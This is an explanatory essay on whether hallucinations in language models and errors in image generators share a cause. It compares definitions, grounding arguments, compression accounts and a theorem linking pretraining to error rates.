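# Do hallucinations in text models and errors in image models have the same cause?

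## What counts as a hallucination in text and as an error in an image?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce plausible output that is false, or that its source does not support, and present it as true. This is usually called a hallucination. In 2023, for example, a lawyer filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited six precedents ChatGPT had made up. Image generators, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture, also make errors, such as hands with six fingers, lettering that spells nothing and real landmarks with the wrong parts. Many people call these hallucinations too, but "image error" is a more cautious term because using it avoids assuming that the two faults are the same.

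A popular argument is that hallucinations in text and errors in images are the same failure. On this view, both kinds of system reproduce patterns in their training data without grounding, which is a connection to the world that the data describe. This lack of grounding leads to false sentences in text and badly drawn hands in images. Rival explanations attribute the failures to the statistics of learning from finite data, or to the way one particular kind of generator works. All of these explanations need an agreed definition of what they are explaining, and there isn't one. Two of the more explicit definitions in the literature classify very simple cases in opposite ways.

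### How the two kinds of generator work

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. "Paris" should get nearly all the probability after "The capital of France is". After "The mayor of the village is called", the probability is spread over hundreds of names, and the program still has to draw one. Developers train the network on a huge body of text, adjusting its parameters so that the token that actually came next receives more probability. Later training rewards answers that people, or other models, rate highly.

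Many image generators are diffusion models. OpenAI's *Creating video from text*, the page that introduced the video generator Sora, describes the procedure in a sentence: the output starts as something like static, and the model removes the noise over many steps. Training goes the other way. Developers take a real image and add a little random noise, then a little more, until nothing of the picture remains; Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, used 1,000 steps. Each step follows the rule

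q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = N(√(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁, βₜ I)

or, in words: shrink the image slightly and add Gaussian noise of variance βₜ. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and learns to predict the noise, written ε_θ(xₜ, t). To make a new picture, the program draws pure noise, runs the network to estimate what to take away, subtracts a portion, usually adds back a small fresh amount, and repeats. A prompt enters as a further input that steers every step.

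The noise estimate doubles as an estimate of the score function, the direction in which a noisy image must change to become more probable:

s_θ(xₜ, t) = −ε_θ(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

where ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − β) over the steps so far. What the network learns, then, is which way "more like the training images" lies from any noisy starting point. It revises the whole canvas at every step, whereas a language model fixes each token before computing the next. No finger comes first.

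It would be convenient if text meant tokens and images meant diffusion, but plenty of image generators now work on tokens too. *Progressive Checkerboards for Autoregressive Multiscale Image Generation* (2026) sets out the standard recipe. A separate network divides an image into patches and translates each patch into one of a finite set of codes. The generator predicts these codes in sequence, each conditional on the earlier ones,

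P(z₁, …, z_N) = P(z₁) P(z₂ | z₁) … P(z_N | z₁, …, z_N₋₁)

and a decoder turns the finished sequence back into pixels. The formula is the one for text, with codes in place of words. Engineers call this kind of generation autoregressive. OpenAI (2025) described the image generation in its GPT-4o model as autoregressive, in contrast to its earlier generator DALL·E, a diffusion model. *BitDance* (2026) presents a research system of the autoregressive family, and *Balancing Image Compression and Generation with Bootstrapped Tokenization* (2026) describes a hybrid, MAR, that combines the two methods.

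Outsiders cannot tell how some of the most widely used image generators work. OpenAI declined to specify whether its Images 2.0 model of April 2026 uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) covers speed, editing and fidelity to reference photographs, but does not describe the architecture. Newer systems also do work before they generate any pixels. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web, and the latest version, Images 2.6, lets developers set how much the model plans a scene, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). An explanation of image errors that depends on the details of diffusion therefore applies only to some generators, and possibly not to the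 ones that most people use.

### Four kinds of image error and two of hallucination

Image errors differ in what a viewer must compare the picture with to notice them. General knowledge of how things look is enough to spot impossible structures, such as fused fingers, joints bent in ways real joints can't bend, or letters that belong to no alphabet. *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (2026), which proposes a scheme for labelling defects, calls these artifacts and counts them as defects regardless of the prompt. It exempts intentional stylization, such as a cubist face.

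Finding where an image departs from its prompt requires reading the prompt. A picture of three cats on a red sofa is fine unless the user asked for two cats, and green eyes are wrong if the prompt specified blue.

An image can be physically plausible and match every word of its prompt but still depict a particular bridge incorrectly, an error that only someone who knows the bridge can catch. The labelling scheme has no obvious category for this. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) does, because it divides text-to-image hallucinations into failures of faithfulness, measured against the prompt, and failures of factuality, measured against established knowledge of the world. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses the term only for what a model generates beyond the prompt and treats alignment with the prompt as a separate dimension. If a prompt asks for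 two cats and the model draws only one, the omission is a hallucination under the survey's definition but seems to be only an alignment failure under the other.

Invented detail is hardest to catch in a reconstruction, because the user may have no other record of the scene to check it against. The input is a measurement, such as a blurred photograph or an incomplete scan, and the output is supposed to show what was there. Computer vision researchers used the word "hallucination" for adding such detail long before it was applied to chatbots, and for them it was the goal. In 1999, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a "face hallucination" algorithm that added plausible detail to low-resolution faces. The resulting face may be sharp and anatomically perfect but not match the person who was photographed.

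Text has a shorter list of error types than images do. *HAD* (2025) defines hallucination as output that appears credible but is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context provided, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In the factual example, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse. In the other, a model is asked to summarize an article in which a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, and it writes that the company exceeded expectations. This summary contradicts its source, so it would be a hallucination even if the article were mistaken.

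The lists match only in part. A false picture of a real bridge resembles the Murakami answer. A wrongly restored face resembles the bad summary, since the input was meant to determine the content in both cases. But the extra cat is like a five-line poem written for a user who asked for four lines, and Liu and colleagues explicitly distinguish failures to follow instructions from hallucination. Impossible structure, the best-known fault of image generators, has no common counterpart in text. The closest is perhaps a garbled or ungrammatical sentence, which current language models seldom produce.

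### Two definitions that pull apart

Liu and colleagues, in a paper first posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, begin with an example about Sherlock Holmes. A passage says he lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where he lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering would call it true. Both are right by their own standards, so a definition of hallucination has to specify which standard applies.

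It has several parts. A reference world W fixes which states of affairs are possible and which rules hold. A view function picks out what the model could observe of that world. A conflict policy P settles which source wins when sources disagree, for instance that the document overrides background knowledge. Together they yield a truth function T that labels any claim c, for an input x, as true, false or unknown. Let C(y) be the set of claims that a user can observe in the output y. Then y hallucinates if and only if

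there is some c in C(y) with T(x, c) = false.

A text counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one false claim, but a claim whose truth is unknown is not enough. This definition is narrower than some older ones, since summarization researchers commonly count any addition that the source does not support, even a true one.

Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate *internal* world modeling, and they want to exclude cases in which training has rewarded a confident answer despite the model's uncertainty. Their formula cannot exclude these cases because it depends on whether a claim is false, not on what inside the model produced it. But the formula is more useful than the description for studying causes. If a hallucination were by definition the product of a bad internal model of the world, no experiment could test whether bad internal models cause hallucinations.

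The definition that Aithal and colleagues gave for diffusion models contains no claims and no truth. They write q(x) for the real data distribution, the one from which the training examples come, and define the set of hallucinations as

H_ε(q) = {x : q(x) < ε}

with ε either zero or too small to matter. A generated image belongs to the set when the process that supplied the training images would practically never have supplied it. Mere novelty does not qualify, since an image can be absent from the training set and still be the sort of thing the distribution yields.

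Their toy dataset shows the difference. Each image has three columns, which can hold a triangle on the left, a square in the middle and a pentagon on the right, each appearing with probability one half. That allows eight combinations, none of which repeats a shape. A diffusion model trained on these images still repeated a shape in a small fraction of its outputs. Such an image is an error because it lies outside the support of q, the set of outputs to which q assigns non-negligible probability, and not because it misrepresents anything in the world.

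### The viaduct and the hand

The Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland carries a single railway track over the River Finnan. One of the prompts on OpenAI's Sora page names the viaduct and asks for a steam train on it, and the resulting clip shows a second track. Two-track railways are common, and the training data surely included many pictures of them, so the second track would be unremarkable if the prompt had not named Glenfinnan, where it is false. (The prompt is also wrong to say that the viaduct crosses over the West Highland Line, which runs along the top of it.) The clip also shows a carriage bending along its length as it takes the curve, which is an impossible structure, so a single clip can contain errors of different kinds.

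A generated portrait of an invented woman might show six fingers on one hand. Aithal and colleagues obtained hands like this from a diffusion model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, and they attribute them to the way such models blend neighbouring patterns in the data. Such a hand lies outside the distribution of those photographs, but the portrait isn't inaccurate about anyone, because the woman does not exist and has no true number of fingers.

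The same two tests can go over the other errors, with q covering all the training data regardless of prompt, and with the assumption that a picture of a named thing counts as a claim about it:

| Output | False of a specified world? | Outside the training distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| "Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize" | Yes | No; it reads like many true sentences |
| Summary that turns a missed target into a success | Yes, by the article | No |
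| Glenfinnan Viaduct with a second track | Yes | No |
| Sharp face, restored from a blur, of the wrong person | Yes | No |
| Six-fingered hand in an invented scene | No | Yes |
| Three cats where the prompt asked for two | No | No |

The false viaduct and the wrong face belong in the same group as the false sentences. The hand shows the opposite pattern, and both tests miss the third cat.

This pattern is less firm than it looks in the table, because each definition leaves the user something to choose. Suppose q describes only pictures captioned "Glenfinnan Viaduct". Genuine photographs of that bridge never show a second track, so the clip falls outside the support and the two tests agree. They still measure different things, because if enough people put that caption under photographs of some double-track viaduct, the clip would be back inside the support but just as false as before. The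 result for the hand also depends on the user's choices. Some people have six fingers on a hand, so a distribution over all the world's photographs gives such pictures some probability. Liu and colleagues built their definition for language models but allow the reference world to consist of rules, so a user who includes the rule "five fingers to a hand" can make the portrait false.

The difference matters because critics of generative AI like to compare the two kinds of error. In *Sora can't handle the truth*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus examined a Sora clip of a monkey playing chess in a park. The user had requested the monkey, but Marcus objected to the board, which had seven rows of seven squares, and to the three kings, only one of which was on the board. He called this the visual equivalent of ChatGPT's false claim that he owns a pet chicken named Henrietta. By the two tests,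 the cases are close to opposites. The sentence about Henrietta is ordinary in form but false of a real man, while the board can't misreport a game because it depicts no actual one. Marcus himself presumes that nothing like the board occurred in the training data. The two errors may still share a cause, as he argues, but their likeness is not evidence that they do.

### When does a picture amount to a claim?

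The verdict on the viaduct depends on assuming that the picture is about that bridge. A declarative sentence normally names its subject and says something about it, but a picture does neither by itself. An ordinary photograph is physically linked to a place because light from the place reached the camera. A generated picture has no such link, so any connection to Glenfinnan comes from words and use, such as the prompt, a caption, or the page where someone publishes it.

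Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* describes a clip of a woman in sunglasses walking down a city street at night. Neither she nor the street exists. When the clip is shown as a demonstration, nothing about her can be wrong, because it isn't presented as footage of a real person. The same clip would be a false report if it appeared under a news headline about last night's crowds in Tokyo.

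Text has this problem too, in a milder form. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, the imaginary country in a Marx Brothers film. The model has a document that calls the country fictional but still answers "Freedstadt". That answer is a hallucination, though it would be fine in a comic sketch. Liu and colleagues concede that whoever builds the evaluation must decide how to turn an output into a set of claims. That decision is much bigger for pictures. The viaduct clip depicts a number of arches, a colour of grass, a blue sky and a length of train, and hardly anyone would call the blue sky a false claim about Scottish weather, especially if the prompt asked for it. A reasonable rule is to count as claims only what a viewer would be entitled to conclude, given the caption and the purpose. Under that rule, the second track matters a good deal in a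 railway guide but very little on a birthday card.

It is fairly easy to say what counts as an error in two kinds of image. The first is a reconstruction, which implies a factual claim because it is meant to show what was in front of the lens or inside the patient. The second is a generated image that contains sentences, as many now do. Tech Times' *OpenAI Previews ChatGPT Images 2 Generation Model with Real-World Intelligence* (2026) reports that users can have the model lay out a magazine page or an entire magazine. A wrong date on such a page is a false statement, so the definition for text applies unchanged.

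### What "confident" can mean

People often add that hallucinations are confident, which can refer to the wording or to the probability the model gives its answer. "Fosse won" is worded more confidently than "I think Fosse won", and Liu and colleagues insist that an evaluation should distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". Under their definition, a hedged claim can count as a hallucination only if it includes something checkable, such as a probability of 70%. The wording may not match the model's probabilities, as when a model writes "certainly" before a name after spreading probability across many candidates. A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right.

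An image has no equivalent of the word "perhaps", so viewers respond to how finished it looks. Marcus wrote of the chess image that it is "detailed and sharp; it projects an authority and reality that did not happen". But sharpness is a matter of style. A pencil sketch of the same seven-by-seven board would be just as wrong and look much less authoritative, while the likelihood of such a board would be the same.

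Token-based image generators assign probabilities to their codes just as language models do to words, but each code stands for a patch of the image, and no single patch determines how many kings there are. For diffusion models, Aithal and colleagues found that samples that end up outside the support of the training distribution tend to vary more over the last steps of noise removal. The finished picture doesn't show this variation. The measure also tracks departure from that distribution rather than falsehood, so a well-drawn viaduct wrongly given two tracks could still score low.

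## How is missing grounding supposed to explain both?

A two-track Glenfinnan Viaduct looks as finished as a correct one, and an invented Nobel laureate reads like a real one. The grounding argument traces both errors to something the systems never had, which is contact with the bridge or the prize. People usually put the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Training gives a system only patterns in its data, such as which words tend to follow which, or which arrangements of colour tend to occur together.
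2. Nothing ties those patterns to the things they are about.
3. A system without such a tie cannot tell a true output from a merely plausible one, so it will produce falsehoods wherever the two differ.
4. All of this holds for pixels as well as for words.

If the premises are right, false sentences and faulty images have one cause.

Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* is a typical statement of the view. It uses "hallucinations" for both advice to add glue to pizza and pictures with extra fingers. In it, Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, states premise 1 in terms of next-word prediction, which diffusion models don't do. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech states premise 2, that the models "lack physical grounding." She says they have plenty of theories about tennis but cannot play it.

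Not every explanation of this kind needs premise 2. In its 2024 Generative AI Profile, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls false output "confabulation" and treats it as a natural result of building models to approximate the statistical distribution of their training data. This account covers more than text, though its example is a language model predicting the next word. It relies on premise 1 but not on the missing tie in premise 2.

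Premise 3 explains outputs that are plausible but false, not image errors such as a six-fingered hand. Such a hand lies outside the training distribution, so a system that had learned the patterns perfectly, and nothing else, would hardly ever draw one. The system must have failed to learn or reproduce the patterns correctly, and the four premises don't identify what went wrong.

### From a Chinese dictionary to an octopus

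The idea of grounding comes from a question Harnad (1990) posed in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*: how could the symbols inside a computer program mean anything to the program itself? The programs he had in mind follow rules for manipulating symbols by their shape, and any meaning the symbols have comes from the people who read them. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The learner would go from one string of characters to another, "never coming to a halt on what anything meant".

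Harnad's proposed solution was to connect the simplest symbols to the senses. A system would first form copies of the shapes horses cast on the retina, letting it tell one horse from another. It would then learn which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" would name whatever has those features. Descriptions built from such names would inherit the names' connection to the world. He thought neural networks were natural candidates for learning the features.

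This argument concerns understanding, not accuracy. If the dictionary in the example is correct, someone could copy out its entries without understanding them and still write nothing false. People who have seen plenty of horses also still say false things about them.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, brought the puzzle to language models. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

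whose members are pairs (e, i) of an expression e and a communicative intent i that somebody can use it to evoke. A system that sees only expressions, they argue, has too little to go on to learn the relation. In their story, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict how one of them replies to the other, and eventually it cuts the cable and takes that person's place.

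The octopus handles small talk well. Then the remaining correspondent describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with anything, so it gives a stock reply, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, when a bear attacks and the correspondent asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

Unlike Harnad's dictionary, the octopus story yields a prediction about performance, which is that patterns in text will be enough for familiar conversation but not for tasks that depend on details of the world. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" But the prediction has held up badly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that later models often give plausible answers to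 questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. A defender could reply that plausible answers are exactly the problem, but that objection is about whether the answers are true, while the octopus story was about whether they make sense.

Bender and Koller also claimed less than people now attribute to them. They warned against confusing what a speaker intends with the truth about the world, since speakers can be mistaken or lie. Their argument covers systems trained only to predict text, and they accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs. In one of their thought experiments, a model learns from English text and a very large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. It can't answer, because its training never linked words to parts of pictures. Image generators that follow prompts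 learn from captioned pictures, which provide that link, so the octopus argument as originally written doesn't apply to them.

### An island that was not in the kitchen

If language models hallucinate because they have only text, giving them pictures should help. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had heard at conferences that combining vision with language would ground the language and eliminate hallucinations, and they set out to check this in their essay *Hello, Multimodal Hallucinations*.

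Davis asked GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, about a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen that the pair had used in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. The model described the room correctly in general terms, including the blue cabinets and the table on the right. It counted two partly visible chairs where the pair count three, and three drawers that pull straight out where they count six, though they allow that other answers about the drawers are defensible. When Davis asked further questions, the model left out things that were there and added a free-standing island. In another follow-up, it invented a refrigerator.

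This test used one photograph, a handful of questions and a model from 2023. Marcus and Davis expected that someone would fix the example and that others like it would turn up. The test shows that training on pictures had not eliminated hallucination, but finding out whether it had made hallucination rarer would require comparing models with and without such training.

The refrigerator is also a hallucination in the ordinary sense, not an image error, because GPT-4V was reading a picture and writing text. The essay has only one sentence about image generators and one example, a picture someone sent the authors as they were finishing. It describes image synthesis as different but reports "signs of the same issues" there, without explaining what the mechanism would be.

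They argue that language models "lack stable models of the world" and therefore plan badly and reason unreliably. They contrast these models with SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970 to answer questions about toy blocks and move them on command. SHRDLU kept an explicit record of where every block was, and it had rules, such as that no two blocks can occupy the same place. Such a program can check a sentence against its record before printing it.

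But SHRDLU's blocks were virtual, and its programmer had fixed what each word stood for, so on Harnad's argument its symbols meant nothing to the program itself. SHRDLU had a stable world model but no grounding. Lacking grounding and lacking a stable world model are therefore different problems, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

The world-model diagnosis does have an advantage with images. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* applies it to both text and video. Its example is a generated clip in which a dog loses its collar as it runs behind a love seat, and the love seat then becomes a sofa. According to the article, both kinds of model predict what is plausible next without a clearly defined model of the scene that they keep updating. This at least offers an explanation for the six-fingered hand, since a generator that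 represented a hand as an object with five fingers could use that representation to constrain the drawing. Experts disagree about whether current systems lack such representations. In the same article, Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that a language model "already has a very good world model" which nobody quite understands.

The kitchen test raises a worry that the grounding argument may be untestable. Before multimodal models, pictures seemed to be what models lacked. Once a model with pictures had failed, Marcus and Davis described it as lost in correlations "between words and pixels". That may be right, but if any error that remains after adding a new kind of input is taken as proof that the input wasn't real grounding, no experiment could count against the argument. Its defenders need to say beforehand what would count as grounding.

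### Three things "grounding" can mean

Coelho Mollo and Millière found five uses of "grounding" in the literature. One concerns how speakers establish that they have understood each other, and another concerns how words get meaning from their relations to other words. The other three are relevant to errors.

Referential grounding is whatever makes a representation about a particular thing. The name "Paris" has it, and so, arguably, does a map of Paris.

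Sensorimotor grounding connects words to perception and movement, for example by linking "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. Harnad proposed this kind of grounding, and Anandkumar asks for it in the remark about tennis. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it isn't enough to make words, or anything else, refer to things in the world. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The network would form rich links between "football" and kicking, but it would still be connecting one kind of record with another, and we would still need to explain how the records came to be about footballs.

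A system has evidential grounding if, when it produces an output, it has access to evidence about the thing it describes. Of the five senses of grounding that Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish, the closest is epistemic grounding, a link to a store of information. They include facts held in a model's own parameters, but those are better treated separately here because they are more like memory, and what a system remembers may be wrong.

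Suppose two people sketch the Glenfinnan Viaduct. One has heard of it but has never seen it, even in a picture, while the other has a photograph on the desk. Their sketches are equally about the same bridge, and both people can see and have ridden on trains. The first person lacks only evidence of what this bridge looks like, and so may well draw two tracks when it has one.

The four premises rely on all three senses of grounding without marking the shifts between them. Premise 1, that the system gets only patterns in data, owes much of its plausibility to the sensorimotor sense, because people learn about tennis partly by playing it. Premise 2, that nothing ties the patterns to what they are about, relies on the referential sense. Premise 3, that the system can't tell true from plausible, relies on the evidential sense. As it stands, premise 3 therefore doesn't follow from premise 2, because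 a system could refer perfectly well and still be unable to tell whether its output was true, like the person with no photograph.

A defender can repair the argument by using the evidential sense throughout. Premise 2 then becomes the claim that a system has no evidence about its subject while it generates, which is true of a chatbot or an image generator working only from a prompt. This version is narrower, since it is no longer about the nature of meaning, but it can be tested. It fits the viaduct much better than the hand of an invented woman, because no evidence about that particular hand exists and the training photographs already contained plenty of evidence about hands in general.

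### Training data come from the world

An obvious reply to the claim that nothing ties a model's patterns to the world is that people wrote the training text, much of it about things they had seen. Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this reply into a two-part argument about reference.

The first part is causal. Text carries information about the world because the world affects the people who write it, just as smoke carries information about fire because fire produces it. The connection is indirect, but so are many of the connections between people and the things they talk about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, yet they can still refer to it. On this view, a language model also receives information from people and passes it on.

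Something that represents the world must be able to get it wrong, which requires a standard for getting it right. A causal connection isn't enough to provide one. Fire causes smoke, for example, but smoke can't be mistaken about fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière find this standard in later training, when people rank a chatbot's answers partly by whether they are true and developers adjust the model to produce answers that would rank highly. Stating facts correctly then becomes part of the model's function. They suggest, more tentatively, that some prompts can also supply such a standard.

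Coelho Mollo and Millière's account poses a problem for people who blame hallucination on missing reference. A model that gives a false answer misrepresents the world, which it can do only if it is capable of representing the world. They add that a representation need not be accurate. Prey animals often register a predator where there is none, because false alarms do them little harm, and those alarms still represent predators. Referential grounding therefore makes error possible and does not protect against it.

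Not everyone accepts that language models have referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the sense of grounding that matters for meaning but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. The example of the prey animals suggests that it does very little to make a model's output true, so the dispute doesn't much affect the explanation of errors.

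Image generators make errors of shape, such as fused fingers and bent railway carriages, which counts against distance from the world as the main cause of error. Photographs are physically linked to the scene, while sentences pass through somebody's perception, memory and choice of words. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention the possible argument that a model can get at properties such as shape more directly through images, because images resemble what they show. If distance from the world were the main cause of error, image generators should be best at shape.

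They also conclude that the image generator DALL-E 2 and the image-matching model CLIP are worse candidates for referential grounding than a text-only chatbot, even though both were trained on captioned pictures, because nothing in that training rewarded truth. This judgment covers systems from 2022 and earlier, and they allow that developers could train later multimodal models for truthfulness. On their view, the chatbot had referential grounding and the older image generator lacked it, yet both made errors.

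### Compression as a rival cause

A different explanation also covers both text and images, while granting that the data come from the world. In a 2023 essay for the *New Yorker*, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail, and software fills in something reasonable when it displays the picture. Chiang's best example was a photocopier that saved space by storing similar-looking patches of a page only once. When it copied a floor plan, it labeled three rooms of different sizes with the same area, in clearly legible digits. The copier had scanned the real plan, so the error didn't come from a lack of evidence.

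Information theory sets a lower limit on the damage. Let X be an original, X̂ its reconstruction, and d(X, X̂) a measure of how far apart they are. If the reconstruction can carry at most R bits of information about the original, the smallest achievable average error is

D(R) = min E[d(X, X̂)], subject to I(X; X̂) ≤ R

where I(X; X̂) is the information that the reconstruction carries about the original. D(R) never rises as R grows, so a bigger store permits smaller errors.

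Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026) take this idea furthest in *Do You Remember?*, a July preprint. They describe memory as lossy compression and recall as decompression, and call hallucination an inherent property of the process rather than a defect. Their system turns a picture of a face into 1,024 codes, a compression of about 200 to 1, and passes the codes through a language model. A diffusion decoder, meant to rebuild the face, produced clear faces from the original codes but noise from the language model's internal states.

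An earlier trial had seemed to recover a blurred facial outline from those same states. Yu and colleagues later concluded that the outline reflected what the decoder had learned about faces in general and contained no real information about the picture. This is a small example of typical content replacing particular content that has been lost, as the compression account predicts.

Yu and colleagues also built compressed memories with 64, 256 and 1,024 slots from about 99,000 face photographs. As the number of slots increased, the average distance between ten unseen photographs and their reconstructions fell from 0.123 to 0.100 to 0.056. One would expect this decrease from D(R), but ten photographs is a very small test set. These experiments measure how closely one face resembles another. They don't count false statements or malformed hands, so they don't test the claim about hallucination,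 which the researchers propose as part of a theoretical framework for unifying their results.

Compression works well as a common cause of the Murakami answer and the viaduct, where something common replaced a rare detail. It explains the hand less well, because five fingers is about as regular a fact as a collection of photographs contains, and regularities take the least space to store. One possible reply is that a pixel-by-pixel measure of error counts a sixth finger as a small change, so compression does little to prevent it. But then the choice of error measure, rather than compression, explains the extra finger.

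### Three tests of a shared cause

Missing grounding can be the shared cause only if text models and image models both lack it. Whether they do depends on what "grounding" means.

| Sense | Chatbot | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Disputed; Coelho Mollo and Millière think training for truthfulness supplies it | Disputed; Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that DALL-E 2 has it |
| Sensorimotor | Missing if it learned from text alone | Present to a limited degree, through captioned pictures |
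| Evidential | Missing unless someone supplies documents or the system searches for them | Missing unless someone supplies reference images or the system searches for them |

Only evidential grounding is clearly missing from both, and only while they work from a prompt alone.

The next test is whether supplying the missing evidence reduces both kinds of error. A chatbot would get documents about the subject, and an image generator would get photographs of the bridge. A fair experiment would compare relevant evidence with irrelevant material of the same length, in case a longer input helps by itself. Failure would be hard to interpret, because a system can receive evidence and not use it. GPT-4V had the image of the kitchen and still described a refrigerator that wasn't there. Success would be ambiguous too, because compression also predicts that a system will do better with the original than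 with its own compressed copy. Changing the model's size would distinguish the two explanations better, because only compression predicts that a larger model will make fewer errors without new evidence at the moment of answering.

The hardest test for the grounding argument is the last one, whether any other cause predicts the errors better. A chatbot working from a prompt alone has no more evidence about the capital of France than about the mayor of a small village, yet it gets the capital right and may well make up the mayor's name. The same image generator draws one hand correctly and the next with six fingers. Grounding is missing in all of these cases, so its absence can't explain why some outputs fail and others don't. An explanation that predicts which outputs will fail, for instance because a fact was rare in the training data, has an advantage unless the grounding argument predicts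 some part of the pattern that the other explanation misses.

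## Does learning from finite data produce errors in both text and images?

A chatbot's training data mentions the capital of France many thousands of times, but it may mention the mayor of a small village only once or never. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem relating this difference to how often a model errs. The revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), renumbers the theorems. Theorem numbers below are from the 2025 preprint.

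The theorem is about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to imitate a large body of text. It assumes that this text contains no errors, so it doesn't cover mistakes copied from the training data. A model trained on such text could avoid errors entirely by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by reciting a training document picked at random. But it would then do badly at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the whole distribution of the text, and the theorem concerns models that do this well.

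### Turning a generator into a classifier

Let X be a finite set of plausible outputs, divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Write p for the training distribution, which gives errors no probability, and p̂ for the distribution of the model's outputs. The model's error rate is the probability it gives to E:

err = p̂(E)

Kalai and colleagues define a task called Is-It-Valid, which is to tell whether an output x is valid or an error. A coin toss decides where each x comes from. On heads it is drawn from the training distribution, so it is valid, and on tails it is drawn from the set of errors, with every error equally likely. Any generator can be used for this task by labeling x valid if p̂(x), the probability the generator gives x, is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Since 1/|E| is the probability of each error on tails, the rule labels x valid when the generator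 is more likely to produce it than a random draw from the errors is. The share of outputs the rule mislabels is err_iiv.

Corollary 1 connects the quiz to the model's own output:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats the two ways of getting a question wrong separately. One way is for the rule to accept an error. Each accepted error comes up in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), where the factor of 1/2 comes from the coin flip. The model produces that error with probability above 1/|E|, since otherwise the rule would have rejected it. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

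The rule can also reject valid outputs. Let B be the set of all outputs it rejects. Everything in the training distribution is valid, so the rule's mistakes on B have probability p(B)/2 in the quiz. Let δ be the gap between p̂(B) and p(B). The model then gives B a probability of at least p(B) − δ. B contains at most |V| valid outputs, each with model probability at most 1/|E|, so at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E| falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound. Theorem 1 extends the bound to models that answer prompts, where |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt and |E| is the smallest number of wrong ones.

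The bound can be very close to the model's real error rate. Suppose a person's birthday never occurs in the training data, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, and the rule rejects them all. It classifies every error correctly and the true date incorrectly, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364 and the model's real error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 0.9973.

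### Why δ should be small

The term δ measures calibration, though only at one threshold. Kalai and colleagues have a neat argument that pretraining pushes it towards zero. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training examples. Let A be the set of outputs above the threshold. Multiply the probability of everything in A by a factor s, then rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one. The loss changes by

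−p(A) log s + log(s·p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A))

and the slope of this at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), whose size is exactly δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training still has an easy improvement to make. The argument requires a model flexible enough to make that adjustment, which large networks presumably are.

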